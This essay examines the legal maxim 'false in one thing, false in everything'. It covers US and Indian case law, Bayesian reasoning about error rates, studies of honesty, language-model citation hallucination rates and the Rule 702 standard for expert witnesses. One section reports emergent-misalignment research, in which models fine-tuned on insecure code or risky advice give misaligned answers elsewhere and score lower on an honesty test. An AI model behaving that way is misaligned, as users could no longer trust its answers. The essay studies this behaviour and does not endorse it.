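Parker quoted John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence and thought the maxim worthless. Wigmore argued that its mild form contains some truth that everyone already knows, and that its stronger forms are "absolutely false as a maxim of life". He saw no use in telling juries what they may do anyway. He also thought the maxim did harm in practice, because people misunderstood it and lawyers used it to win new trials over trivial points.

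The District of Columbia's highest court abandoned the falsus in uno instruction in *Kinard*, a shoplifting case. Store detectives had stopped a man with four sheets and two pillowcases, and his defence was that he was exchanging them for his aunt. One detective testified that the two detectives had not discussed the case before trial, and the other testified that they had. The defence asked for the instruction, and the trial judge refused. The court upheld the conviction and told trial judges to stop using the instruction.

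Harris gave two main reasons besides Parker's. The first is that the instruction is confusing. A judge tells jurors to weigh all the testimony, then says that they may disregard a deliberate liar's. Because this sounds like a rule with an exception, jurors might conclude that they may not wholly reject a witness who is honest but hopelessly wrong. The second is that the instruction can distract jurors. Harris quoted a 1949 Nebraska ruling warning that they may try to guess which witness the judge has in mind and then treat the judge's supposed opinion as evidence. New Hampshire's highest court had already called the maxim worthless in 1944, and Rhode Island's ruled in 1970 that giving the instruction would be an error from then on.

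These objections mostly concern how a judge's words affect a jury, and New York's practice is one way to avoid the worst of them. According to the notes that Just Security reprints, judges there routinely include the paragraph in the standard instructions, and an appeals court has held that a judge may not refuse it to a defendant just because nothing suggests that a witness lied. If nearly every jury hears the same paragraph, no jury has much reason to take it as a hint that the judge doubts a witness, though the paragraph is still superfluous.

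### Oregon and the case for the maxim

By contrast, a nineteenth-century Oregon statute requires judges to instruct juries, "on all proper occasions", that a witness who is false in one part of their testimony may be distrusted in others. Lawyers call this the "witness false in part" instruction. Until 2013, the statute said that such a witness "is to be distrusted".

The dispute over what counts as a proper occasion for the instruction reached the state's supreme court through a sexual abuse trial. The complainant and the defendant, who is Black, gave opposite accounts of what happened in his parked car. A police report quoted her as saying that she did not run because "a strong muscular black man" could catch her. At trial she denied having mentioned his race, and the officer testified that he had written down her exact words. The defence asked for the instruction, but the trial judge refused,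 and the jury convicted.

The Oregon Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in 2019. Judge Landau quoted Wigmore and reasoned that omitting the instruction was unlikely to have affected the verdict, since it would not have required jurors to do anything and the defence had already called the complainant a liar in closing.

The supreme court disagreed and reversed the conviction. In *State v. Payne*, Justice Nakamoto (2020) held that a judge must give the instruction on request if the evidence, viewed most favourably to the requesting party, would let a jury find that a witness consciously lied about a material issue. The instruction "is not disfavored in Oregon". The defence lawyer's speech could not replace it, because the judge had told jurors that lawyers' arguments are not evidence.

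Nakamoto also gave the best modern argument for the maxim. People tend to presume that sworn testimony is true, and the instruction counteracts that presumption. General advice about credibility does not tell jurors what they can do once they have caught a witness lying. Most important, a witness who knowingly breaks the oath on one point may well have broken it on others, since the oath covered all of the testimony. Story made much the same argument in 1822. A deliberate lie shows that the oath failed to restrain the witness at least once, while an honest mistake about a date does not break the oath.

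Another argument for the maxim is that it deters lying. If jurors disregard only the false part of a witness's testimony, the witness has little to fear from adding a lie. But disregarding all of the testimony often harms someone else, as it would harm the injured worker if the jury ignored everything the toxicologist said.

The oath argument justifies suspicion of a witness who has lied, but it does not show how much, because people who lie on the stand usually have a reason to lie about that particular thing. A witness may hide an affair and tell the truth about a car crash. Whether one falsehood predicts others is partly a statistical question.

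Oregon's judges have since had to distinguish lies from mistakes. In *Bitz*, a man fired a shotgun during a fight outside his home and said it was a warning shot, fired because another man had threatened to run people over. His fiancée supported his account of the threat but testified that she had not seen the gun, although she was close by when it went off. The trial court gave the "false in one thing" instruction at the prosecution's request, and the prosecution urged the jury to discount her testimony. The appellate court reversed the convictions in December 2024. The video was dark, the scene was chaotic and no witness had contradicted her about the gun, so the jury could only have guessed that she was lying.

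Mooney explained that two witnesses who describe an event differently do not show that either one lied, because they may have stood in different places or remembered different things. A flat denial of an earlier statement that someone else recorded can be enough to show a lie, as in *Payne*, and so can two accounts that cannot both be true. The same court applied the *Payne* test again in July 2026 in *State v. Pleasure*, where Judge Pagán (2026) agreed that the trial judge was right to refuse the instruction to a defendant who relied on a victim's varying reports of how much pain she had been in.

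One Oregon conviction was overturned because the judge omitted the jury instruction on this maxim, and others were overturned because the judge gave it. Wigmore had predicted something like this.

### Asylum cases and other trials without a jury

The maxim has the most force today in American immigration courts, where judges decide asylum claims without a jury. Enying Li made two separate claims of past persecution, and an immigration judge disbelieved one because her testimony about it was materially inconsistent. In *Li v. Holder*, Judge Bea (2013) held that the immigration judge could use the maxim to disbelieve the other claim as well. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, repeated in April that its cases allow such findings. The applicant in that case had testified inconsistently about going to church, which was central to a claim of religious persecution.

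In a 2007 passage quoted in *Jalloh v. Gonzales*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, explained why the maxim suits asylum cases. Asylum applicants rarely have much supporting evidence, so their credibility is almost always crucial. One false document or one piece of false testimony may therefore "infect the balance of the alien's uncorroborated or unauthenticated evidence". Jalloh had submitted two inauthentic documents, and the judge disbelieved his whole account.

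Congress has gone further than Story did. The REAL ID Act of 2005, quoted in the Second Circuit's *Qiao Ling Zheng v. Holder*, lets an immigration judge count any inaccuracy or falsehood against an applicant, whether or not it goes to the heart of the claim. This removes the materiality requirement, and because the Act covers inaccuracies, even an honest mistake can count. In a later order, the Second Circuit repeated that even "wholly ancillary" false evidence may sometimes be enough for the maxim to apply.

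The courts do keep some limits:

- The falsehood must be attributable to the applicant, so a forgery that someone else slipped into the file should not count in the same way.
- The judge must still consider evidence that has independent support.
- A false document that someone used to escape immediate danger should not discredit the rest of the story. The Second Circuit's *Sai Hua Liu v. Gonzales* refused to apply this exception to a woman who admitted that she had obtained a fake sterilisation certificate solely to win asylum.

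The appeals courts disagree about who may apply the maxim. The Ninth Circuit's *Yang v. Lynch* (2016) notes that the Second Circuit lets the Board of Immigration Appeals apply it when it relies on an immigration judge's earlier finding that the applicant was not credible. Willamette Law Online's *Yang v. Lynch* (2016) reports that the Ninth Circuit does not let the Board make credibility findings this way. The Ninth Circuit's position is more logical, because the Board works from papers and has not watched the applicant testify.

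Judges also use the maxim in ordinary trials without a jury. In a 2014 New York dispute over proprietary business information, Justice Emerson disregarded everything one witness had said (Commercial Division Blog, *Court Uses Doctrine of Falsus in Uno, Falsus in Omnibus*, 2014).

The main objections of Parker and Harris disappear in these settings because there is no jury to misread the instruction or guess whom the judge suspects. A judge also has to explain the decision, and the maxim provides a ready-made reason for rejecting testimony that nothing else contradicts. But Wigmore's objection that the maxim is untrue of people still applies when a judge uses it, and appeals courts seldom correct a bad inference. The Second Circuit defers to an immigration judge's view of credibility unless no reasonable fact-finder could have reached it. A frightened person who exaggerated a true story can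 be deported as a result.

### India's rejection

India's courts have rejected the maxim, even though judges there decide criminal cases without juries. BNB Legal's *Falsus In Uno, Falsus In Omnibus* collects the rulings. In *Ugar Ahir v. State of Bihar*, the Supreme Court of India held that the maxim is neither a sound rule of law nor a rule of practice, and that a judge must "separate the grain from the chaff". In *Jakki v. State*, it held that a conviction can stand even if most of the evidence is deficient, as long as the rest is enough to prove guilt. It rejected the maxim again in *Mahendran v. State of Tamil Nadu*.

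India's Supreme Court gave a practical reason for rejecting the maxim in *Gangadhar Behera v. State of Orissa* (2002). Witnesses embellish even true stories, it said, and criminal justice would come to a dead stop if judges threw out all the testimony of everyone who did so. An Indian trial judge can usually check a doubtful witness against other witnesses, medical findings or physical evidence, and keep the parts that hold up. An American immigration judge who hears one person describe what happened in a police cell abroad often has nothing to check it against, so the maxim is tempting there, and mistakes made by applying it are hard to discover.

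## What one proven falsehood shows about the rest

Justice Nakamoto defended the maxim by arguing that a witness who knowingly breaks the oath on one point may well have broken it on others. Wigmore thought the maxim untrue of people. Part of their disagreement is about how much one false statement from a source raises the chance that the next is false too, and neither of them gave a number for this.

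### A worked example

Suppose a court hears from 1,000 sources, including witnesses, experts and AI systems. One hundred of them are unreliable and get 40 percent of their statements wrong. The other 900 get 2 percent wrong. Nobody in court knows which sources are unreliable.

If each of the 1,000 sources makes one statement, the unreliable sources produce 40 false statements and the others produce 18. That is 58 false statements in 1,000, so a statement has a 5.8 percent chance of being false before anyone checks anything.

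Now suppose someone checks a statement and finds it false. It is one of the 58 false statements, 40 of which came from unreliable sources, so the chance that this source is unreliable rises from 10 percent to 40/58, or 69 percent. Unreliable sources are wrong 40 percent of the time and reliable ones 2 percent, so any other statement from this source has about a 28 percent chance of being false (0.69 × 0.40 + 0.31 × 0.02).

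This is nearly five times the original figure, so a juror who ignores the false statement is making a mistake. But 72 percent of the source's other statements are still true, so a juror who applied the maxim and rejected them all would reject about five true statements for every two false ones.

Next, suppose that there are no groups. Every source is wrong 5.8 percent of the time, and each error is independent of the others. The average error rate is the same as before, but after one statement is found to be false, the next still has a 5.8 percent chance of being wrong.

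In both cases, once one statement has proved false, the chance that another is false equals the average error rate plus the variance of the error rates divided by that average. Variance measures how widely the sources' error rates are spread around the average. In the first case it is about 0.013, so the chance is 0.058 + 0.013/0.058, or about 0.28. In the second case all the sources are alike, so the variance is zero and the chance is 0.058.

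How someone found the error also matters. The 69 percent in the first case assumes that one statement was checked and was false. Other results lead to very different conclusions.

| Result of checking | Chance that the source is unreliable | Chance that an unchecked statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing checked | 10% | 5.8% |
| One checked, and it was false | 69% | 28% |
| Two checked, both false | 98% | 39% |
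| Ten checked, one false | 3% | 3% |

A source that fails one of ten checks deserves slightly *more* trust than one that nobody has checked, since an unreliable source would probably have failed about four. A cross-examining lawyer has no reason to mention the nine statements that held up. If the jury hears only about the false one, it will judge the source by the second row of the table when it should use the last.

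The example also assumes that an unreliable source is equally unreliable about everything. Errors often have a cause that affects only some statements. If a laboratory's instrument was badly calibrated one morning, every reading from that morning is suspect, but the previous day's readings are unaffected.

In the toxicologist's report, the four invented references came from a chatbot, the blood results came from a laboratory, and she worked out the dose estimate herself. The manufacturer's side has confirmed that the other thirty-six references exist, but that doesn't show that they support her claims. If the chatbot was the only cause of the errors, they cast no doubt on the blood results, but if the cause was her habit of signing things without checking them, they cast some doubt on the dose estimate too.

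### Whether people who lie once lie again

The worked example is realistic for lying witnesses if some people are much more prone to lie than others. Psychologists and economists have tested this with games in which participants can lie for a reward without being caught.

In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) gave 1,916 people three such tasks, as much as three years apart. In each one, people could claim a win without the researchers knowing whether the claim was true. The tasks differed, and the reward was sometimes money and sometimes a way out of tedious work. The researchers knew how many wins chance alone would produce, so they could estimate how many participants had lied, and they used a statistical model to estimate how consistently the same people lied. In most cases they found strong consistency, and dishonesty was linked to personality traits such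 as low scores on a measure of honesty and humility.

Earlier studies had found much less consistency. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Thielmann says this is because those studies compared very different situations, whereas the three tasks in the new study had the same structure. She also urges caution in generalising from one situation to another.

*Individual cheating in the lab* (Albertazzi, 2021) reports an experiment at the University of Essex in which 249 people had five seconds to pick a colour from a list of sixty and remember it. They then saw three short lists, each worth a different sum, and could claim the money if their colour appeared on one. None of the sixty colours was on the short lists, so every claim was a lie, and 59 percent of participants made one.

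A few days later, the same people reported how much they had earned in the experiment and received whatever they asked for. Some left their claim form in a locker, and others handed it to the experimenter. About 19 percent of the locker group asked for too much, compared with 5 percent of the in-person group. People who had lied about the colour were no more likely to overclaim than people who had told the truth. The correlation was 0.04 in the locker group and 0.08 in the in-person group, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But only about two dozen people in the locker group overclaimed, so a modest link could easily have gone undetected.

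Other researchers have found such a link. Albertazzi describes an earlier study in which Potters and Stoop "accidentally" overpaid some students by five euros. Students who had claimed more wins in a guessing game were less likely to report the overpayment, with a correlation of 0.31. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, 65 people did a task in which obeying a rule cost them money. About a week later, those who had obeyed it more reported lower, and presumably more honest, die rolls, with a correlation of −0.29. These correlations are real but weak, since one behaviour accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the other.

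None of this closely resembles testifying. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, point out that most of the evidence comes from settings where people act alone and no one can detect the lie. A witness can face cross-examination and a perjury charge, and a lie on the stand can ruin somebody else. The games also reward every lie, so they can show that someone who lies for money will probably do so again for the same reward, but not that the person lies when there is nothing to gain.

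The research does support a distinction that some courts already make. When the appeals court in New York considered whether a jury should hear about a witness's earlier lie, it asked whether the two cases involved similar subjects and motives. Thielmann and colleagues found consistency under those conditions. If Hobbs lied about the mask to please the manufacturer, he may also have lied about the worker's other safety habits for the same reason. His lie about a forklift licence, told to get a job, is weaker evidence that he did.

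### Honest mistakes

The traditional maxim ignores honest mistakes, but they can also be evidence about the person who makes them. In *That's not what you said the first time*, Stanley and Benjamin (2016) showed 77 students sixty simple drawings and, in a second experiment, had 150 students study forty objects on a table. The students typed everything they could remember, played a computer game for a few minutes, and then typed what they remembered again.

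Most students were inconsistent, adding items the second time or leaving some out. About 90 percent of the items a student listed both times were correct, compared with roughly 60 to 75 percent of those listed only once. Accuracy did not differ significantly between added and dropped items, although lawyers are taught to attack details that a witness mentions only later.

Students with more inconsistencies were also less accurate on the items they listed *both* times. The correlation was −0.55 across both experiments, but it weakened to −0.25 when the researchers left out a few extreme cases. They suggest that people differ in how sure they need to be before they report a memory. Someone who reports every vague impression will produce more inconsistencies and more errors. The students differed from one another as the sources in the worked example do, but less dramatically.

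Stanley and Benjamin acknowledge that their students had no reason to lie, that only minutes passed between tests, and that real witnesses remember events rather than lists. They also cite an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, who interviewed people twice about a video of a staged crime. The correlation there was only −0.15 and not statistically significant, and 98 percent of the people added at least two details in the second interview. If nearly every honest witness adds details, one changed detail is poor evidence that a witness is unreliable. Stanley and Benjamin conclude that only people with unusually many inconsistencies deserve suspicion.

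### How often language models invent references

A court rarely has any record of how often Hobbs is wrong, so a single error can considerably change its estimate of his reliability. Researchers can measure a language model's error rate by asking it thousands of questions. Once the rate is known, one more error adds very little information. If a chatbot is known to invent a third of its references, readers should expect to find invented ones and should already distrust the rest.

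The rate at which models invent references varies too much for any single figure to be useful. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models invented between 10.2 and 98.4 percent of the biomedical references they were asked for. The five models first released in 2026 invented 35.3 percent, and only 31.8 percent of their responses were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it answered only about half the time, and the share of invented references among those it did supply was about twice that rate. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to answer.

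*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a larger test, *GhostCite* (2026), which covered 13 models, 40 research fields and 375,000 references. Hallucination rates ranged from 14 to 95 percent and differed by as much as 51 percentage points between fields.

The rate of invented references also varies by subject within a single model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a test by Linardon and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o for references on mental health. The model invented 6 percent of those on major depression, but 28 to 29 percent of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o is now old, but newer models also have less text to learn from on rarer subjects. The rate varies with the date of the source too. In *GhostCite*, about 28 percent of the references dated 2000 were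 invented, compared with almost 99 percent of those dated 2025, a year for which the models had little or no training text.

These errors are therefore not independent. A chatbot that invents a reference about an obscure solvent is quite likely to invent others about it, because it had little training data on the subject. The same chatbot may be dependable on aspirin. The four missing articles are a good reason to check everything else the toxicologist took from the chatbot about this solvent, particularly anything recent.

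### Whether errors cluster within one answer

An error can also spread within an answer when later statements build on it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions about research papers. An expert asked about "BVI noise", the sound a rotor blade makes when it meets swirling air left by another blade (blade-vortex interaction). The system took "BVI" to mean "Boundary Value Problem" and went on to discuss the wrong kind of sound source, so every statement that depended on the misreading was also wrong.

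*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) counted the false claims in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. When the final answer was correct, 0.68 percent of the claims were false, or about one false claim for every four pieces of reasoning. In two groups of cases that ended in a false answer, 12.78 and 18.14 percent were false, or about seven false claims per piece. Some of this gap is built in, because the cases were sorted by whether the answer was right, and a wrong answer usually needs at least one false claim. But it does not need seven, and the paper finds that a model often returns to an early mistake, repeats it and builds on it.

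*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, marks the exact words that are wrong in each answer. Of roughly 1,800 answers with an error, 22.1 percent had more than one. The rest had a single faulty passage, often a short one, in otherwise plausible text. This is evidence against the idea that an answer with one false statement is usually false throughout. It does not prove that the errors were independent, since the number of errors an answer can contain depends on how many claims it makes.

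*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also distinguishes errors that disappear when the question is reworded from those that persist however it is phrased. In the first case, the model can produce the correct answer but failed to because of the wording. An error that persists may reflect a gap in what the model has learned, and such a gap is more likely to affect related questions.

### Whether a model that invents sources is worse at other tasks

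The manufacturer's lawyer might argue that a system that makes up articles cannot be trusted to summarize or calculate either. The strength of that argument depends on whether the lawyer is comparing different models or different tasks within one model.

Comparisons across models give the argument some support. *SEER* (2025) asked models to copy out the passages of a text that expressed emotion. The models that made up fewer passages also did better on the task as a whole. Three small models made up the most, with between 12 and 16 percent of their "quotations" missing from the text. Part of this link is automatic, because a made-up quotation also counts as a wrong answer. Still, weak models tend to be weak at many things. GPT-3.5 invented far more references than GPT-4, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that GPT-3.5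 also got more details wrong in references that did exist, 43 percent against 24 percent.

A model can be reliable at one task and unreliable at another. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gave models a large set of documents and asked about their contents. DeepSeek-V3 found and read the right document 88.3 percent of the time. When asked about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, it made up an answer 30.4 percent of the time. A lawyer who saw only the made-up answers would badly underestimate how well the model finds and reads documents.

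Errors in summaries seem to have different causes from invented references. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries written by language models. Among the more capable models, 83 percent of the errors came from misreading the text and 17 percent from adding an outside fact. An invented reference is closer to an outside fact, because the model produces it without a source in front of it. A model's record on references is therefore a poor guide to how it handles a document someone has pasted in.

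These tests leave the question open for calculations. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* included questions that required combining figures from many documents, but left them out of its measure of made-up facts. A wrong total can come from faulty arithmetic as easily as from a made-up fact. If the toxicologist also used the chatbot to work out the dose, the manufacturer's lawyer would do better to redo the calculation than to use the references to cast doubt on it.

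### Emergent misalignment

A dishonest character is a single trait that shows up in many different answers. The closest thing to it in an AI system is **emergent misalignment**, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the original experiment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a finished model extra training, called fine-tuning, on computer code with security holes. Although the code had nothing to do with ethics or politics, the model then gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Later researchers produced the same effect in three families of models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found that a very small adjustment to a model was enough.

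*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from zero to 40.7 percent. The model's score on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. This is evidence that a fault introduced in one area can affect honesty in another. However, most of the general answers were still not misaligned, and the model had done badly on the honesty test even before fine-tuning.

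Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the damage is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity on the same questions before the bad training. The harm follows patterns already present in the model, so even here "false in everything" would be an exaggeration.

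These results do not apply to the toxicologist's chatbot. In each experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model on bad examples and then looked for other bad behaviour. A court, however, has seen one bad answer and wants to know what sort of model produced it. Ordinary models often invent references without any such training, so an invented reference is weak evidence that a model is corrupted.

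One invented reference does little to distinguish a corrupted model from a normal one. Suppose that one model in a hundred is corrupted, that corrupted models invent 45 percent of their references, and that normal ones invent 35 percent. After one invented reference, the chance that the model is corrupted rises from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. Evidence that someone had trained the model on bad material, or that it gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, would give a court a much better reason to distrust its output generally.

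### How jurors treat a witness who is wrong once

Even if one error reveals little, jurors may react strongly to it. Berman (1995), in *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decisionmaking*, showed 300 people, 200 of them undergraduates, a videotaped trial that depended on an eyewitness. In one of four versions, the witness was consistent. In each of the others, he added new information on the stand, contradicted an earlier statement, or contradicted himself while testifying. People who saw inconsistent testimony were less likely to convict.

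Lavis and Brewer (2017), in *Effects of a Proven Error on Evaluations of Witness Testimony*, tested the inference behind the maxim more directly, in two experiments where people were told that a witness had got a single detail wrong. People then had less confidence in the other details and in the account as a whole, because they took the error as a sign that the witness was dishonest or forgetful. There was also some evidence that an error about a *less* important detail made people doubt the other details more. This is the reverse of the traditional maxim, which applies only to falsehoods about material facts. The finding also supports the rule against calling other witnesses to prove a mistake on a side issue, such as where Hobbs stopped for coffee.

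Jurors may not share the law's view that lying is worse than carelessness. *The Curious Case of Courtroom Liars' Credibility* (Lassetter, Tenney and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies in which 1,196 people read about witnesses who had either lied about something or been confused about it. In a courtroom, participants found the liars more credible than the confused witnesses, but only when the false information was unrelated to the subject of the testimony. The effect also seems to depend on the courtroom setting. One plausible explanation is that a person who lies about an affair still remembers the car crash, while someone who confuses basic facts may also be wrong about the crash. If so, jurors could be harder on a toxicologist who was careless than on one who lied about an unrelated matter.

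*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* reports two experiments with college students, which found that an error can hurt a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. People seem to judge whether a witness's confidence matches what the witness knows. Expert reports and chatbot reference lists are both usually written in a confident tone, and the lists don't mark doubtful entries. Either may lose a lot of credibility when one statement or reference proves false.

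Trial lawyers may still overestimate these effects. Trial practitioners who interviewed jurors after verdicts repeatedly found that the jurors had given earlier inconsistent statements less weight than the lawyers expected, according to an account on a blog about drug and medical device litigation (Bexis, 2007). Real jurors have sat through days of other evidence, while participants in an experiment may read a page or two.

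None of the juror experiments shows that people discount testimony by the wrong amount. The witnesses are fictional, so there is no true error rate to compare with the jurors' reactions.

### How people treat an algorithm that errs

Researchers can make that comparison in forecasting experiments because they know how accurate each forecaster is. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict things such as how well business students would do or how many airline passengers would leave each US state. Participants first watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither, and then chose whose forecasts to rely on.

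People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a human who had made the same mistake. This was an overreaction, since the algorithm was the better forecaster.

Researchers disagree about how general this aversion is. People often accept advice from algorithms they have not seen fail, and some newer experiments suggest that people stop relying on an adviser because of an obvious blunder, whether the adviser is a machine or a person.

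Jurors need no training to understand that a cited article does not exist, but they would need a good deal to notice an unsuitable assumption in a dose estimate. An invented reference may therefore damage a witness's credibility more than a more serious but subtler error would. If the toxicologist had also used a well-tested machine-learning model to estimate the worker's exposure, jurors might distrust that model because it is also "AI", even though the chatbot's invented references are not evidence of how well the model performs.

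## The reliability standard for experts, and experts who use AI in their analysis

Because jurors may not notice a flaw in an expert's reasoning, federal law requires the judge to examine the expert's work before the jury hears it. *Rule 702* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2023) sets the standard, and the side that calls the expert must show that the expert meets it.

### What Rule 702 requires

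The witness must be an expert, and the testimony must more likely than not satisfy four further requirements.

| Requirement | What the judge would ask about the toxicologist |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, skill, experience, training or education | Does she know enough about solvents and the liver? |
| (a) The expertise will help the jury | Does her opinion bear on whether this solvent harmed this worker? |
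| (b) Sufficient facts or data | Did she have enough information about his exposure and his health? |
| (c) Reliable principles and methods | Is her way of estimating a dose sound? |
| (d) An opinion that reflects a reliable application of those methods | Did she apply the method properly to this worker, and does her conclusion go further than the result allows? |

The Supreme Court explained how to judge a method in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, over birth defects. The lower courts had rejected their experts under *Frye v. United States* (1923), which let in a scientific method only if its field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court held that the federal rules had replaced that test, and it suggested five questions:

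- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it for publication?
- How often does it give wrong answers?
- Do any standards control how people use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

No single answer is decisive. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court allowed judges to put the same questions to engineers and other experts who are not scientists. The rulemakers' notes of 2000, printed with Rule 702, collect more questions from later cases, such as whether the expert leapt from an accepted premise to an unfounded conclusion, ignored an obvious alternative explanation, or was as careful as in ordinary professional work. The toxicologist would struggle with the last question if she always checks her references before submitting a journal article.

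These questions suit some AI tools well. If the toxicologist had used a machine-learning model to estimate exposure, its developers could test it on workers whose exposure had been measured directly and calculate an error rate. The questions are much harder to answer for a chatbot that she asked for extra references, because its error rate changes with the subject and the age of the source, and no standard governs how she worded the request.

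The notes quote *In re Paoli* (1994), in which the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a party must show that its expert's opinion is reliable, but not that it is correct. Two experts who disagree can therefore both testify. The court also held that "any step that renders the analysis unreliable" makes the testimony inadmissible.

Much would then depend on how the toxicologist used the four missing articles in her report. If she took the exposure level at which liver damage begins from one of them, her comparison of that level with the worker's dose fails. If she added them to a sentence that two real studies already supported, her reasoning may still hold. The judge can find out only by going through the report and questioning her.

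### The 2023 amendment

The party offering an expert already had the burden of proof before 2023, but many judges overlooked it and treated gaps in an expert's data, or mistakes in applying a method, as matters of weight for the jury. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), Daniel Capra, the rulemaking committee's reporter since 1996, attributes part of the confusion to *Daubert*, which mentions the burden in a footnote and recommends cross-examination as the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence. Lawyers on either side could therefore quote the opinion in their favor.

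The committee hesitated to write the burden into Rule 702 because lawyers might then argue that it did not apply to rules without the same wording, but it decided the risk was worth taking. Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* quotes the committee's note, which calls the earlier rulings "an incorrect application" of the rule.

A less noticed change concerns overstatement. In 2016 Eric Lander, then working on a review of forensic science for the president's science advisers, asked Capra whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 as a pretext for a long note on forensic evidence. The committee could not do that, and Capra then drafted a rule barring experts from overstating their conclusions. The Justice Department opposed it, and other members feared endless arguments about words such as "definitely".

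The compromise slightly changed requirement (d). Judges used to ask whether the expert had reliably applied the method, and they now ask whether the *opinion* reflects a reliable application. A fingerprint examiner may compare two prints carefully and still claim more than the method supports by testifying that it never fails. An expert who uses AI could make the same mistake by presenting a model's exposure estimate as exact when the model's estimates are typically off by 40 percent.

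### What an expert may rely on

Rule 703 allows the toxicologist to rely on a laboratory's blood results, and even on inadmissible material if experts in her field would reasonably rely on it. But the party that calls her may disclose the inadmissible material to the jury only if its value in helping jurors evaluate her opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect.

The toxicologist would have trouble bringing a chatbot's answer within this rule. She would need to show that toxicologists reasonably rely on such answers, not just that many of them use chatbots. Even if she did, she normally could not read the answer to the jury as if it were a second expert's opinion.

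### Honesty is normally a question for the jury

Under Rule 702, the judge examines the expert's method, and the jury decides whether the expert is honest. In *Cruz-Vázquez v. Mennonite General Hospital* (2010), a trial judge in Puerto Rico excluded a doctor who seemed biased towards the patients. The federal appeals court in Boston reversed the ruling because bias is for jurors to assess.

In *Rink v. Cheminova* (2005), the federal appeals court in Atlanta said that a judge may not exclude an expert for lacking personal credibility, but may consider, when assessing reliability, whether the expert contrived a method to reach a particular result. The court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had estimated how hot a pesticide became in storage.

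Many rulings about experts who lied about their credentials come from criminal cases in which the lie surfaced only after the verdict. In *Drake v. Portuondo* (2009), the federal appeals court in New York overturned a murder conviction because a prosecution expert had lied about his experience and the prosecutor knew or should have known it. Illinois's highest court ordered a new trial in *People v. Cornille* (1983), an arson case in which the expert had invented his qualifications. But in *Doepel v. United States* (1981), the District of Columbia's highest court let a conviction stand even though an FBI laboratory agent had falsely claimed a master's degree.

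Those courts asked whether the lie could have affected the verdict, not whether a method is reliable. If the other side discovers a false degree before trial, the judge can first check whether the expert's real experience is enough. If it is, the expert can testify, and the jury can hear about the false degree on cross-examination. If it is not, the expert fails Rule 702, and the judge need not decide whether the expert meant to deceive.

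Judges have also excluded experts for presenting other people's work as their own. Drug & Device Law, a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, cites *Shoraka v. Bank of America* (2023), in which a California federal judge excluded a report that consisted almost entirely of paragraphs copied from websites. In *Fox v. Makin* (2025), a challenge to Maine's school vaccination requirements, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine found that the plaintiff's former lawyer had written the expert's report and supplied the articles attached to it. The court excluded the expert, although the plaintiff argued that the opinions rested on the expert's medical experience and common sense. The federal civil rules require the witness to prepare the report. Neither case involved AI, but the same objection applies when a chatbot writes the report.

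In practice, a judge examining an expert's method must decide whether to believe the expert's account of it. If the toxicologist says that she read all thirty-six of the real articles, the judge may doubt her and conclude that her opinion lacks a sufficient basis. That finding is about her credibility, but only on what she did to reach her opinion. A judge who excludes her because she is generally untrustworthy goes further and takes over the jury's job. Some recent rulings on invented citations, such as *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), use language closer to this broader reason for exclusion.

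### *Matter of Weber*: a chatbot checks the damages

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court that handles wills and estates issued an early ruling on an expert who used a chatbot for calculations. A nephew accused his aunt, who managed his trust, of keeping a holiday house in the Bahamas for too long. His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the trust would have earned if she had sold the house and invested the money. Ranson used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check the figures.

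Judge Schopf had several reasons to reject the calculations before considering Copilot. Ranson began the damages period at the end of 2004, although the trust did not own the house until 2008. He omitted the actual sale in 2022, for $485,000, from his supplemental damages report and cited an outdated version of the statute on trust investments. He also skipped the analysis that he called the industry standard, because it was too expensive.

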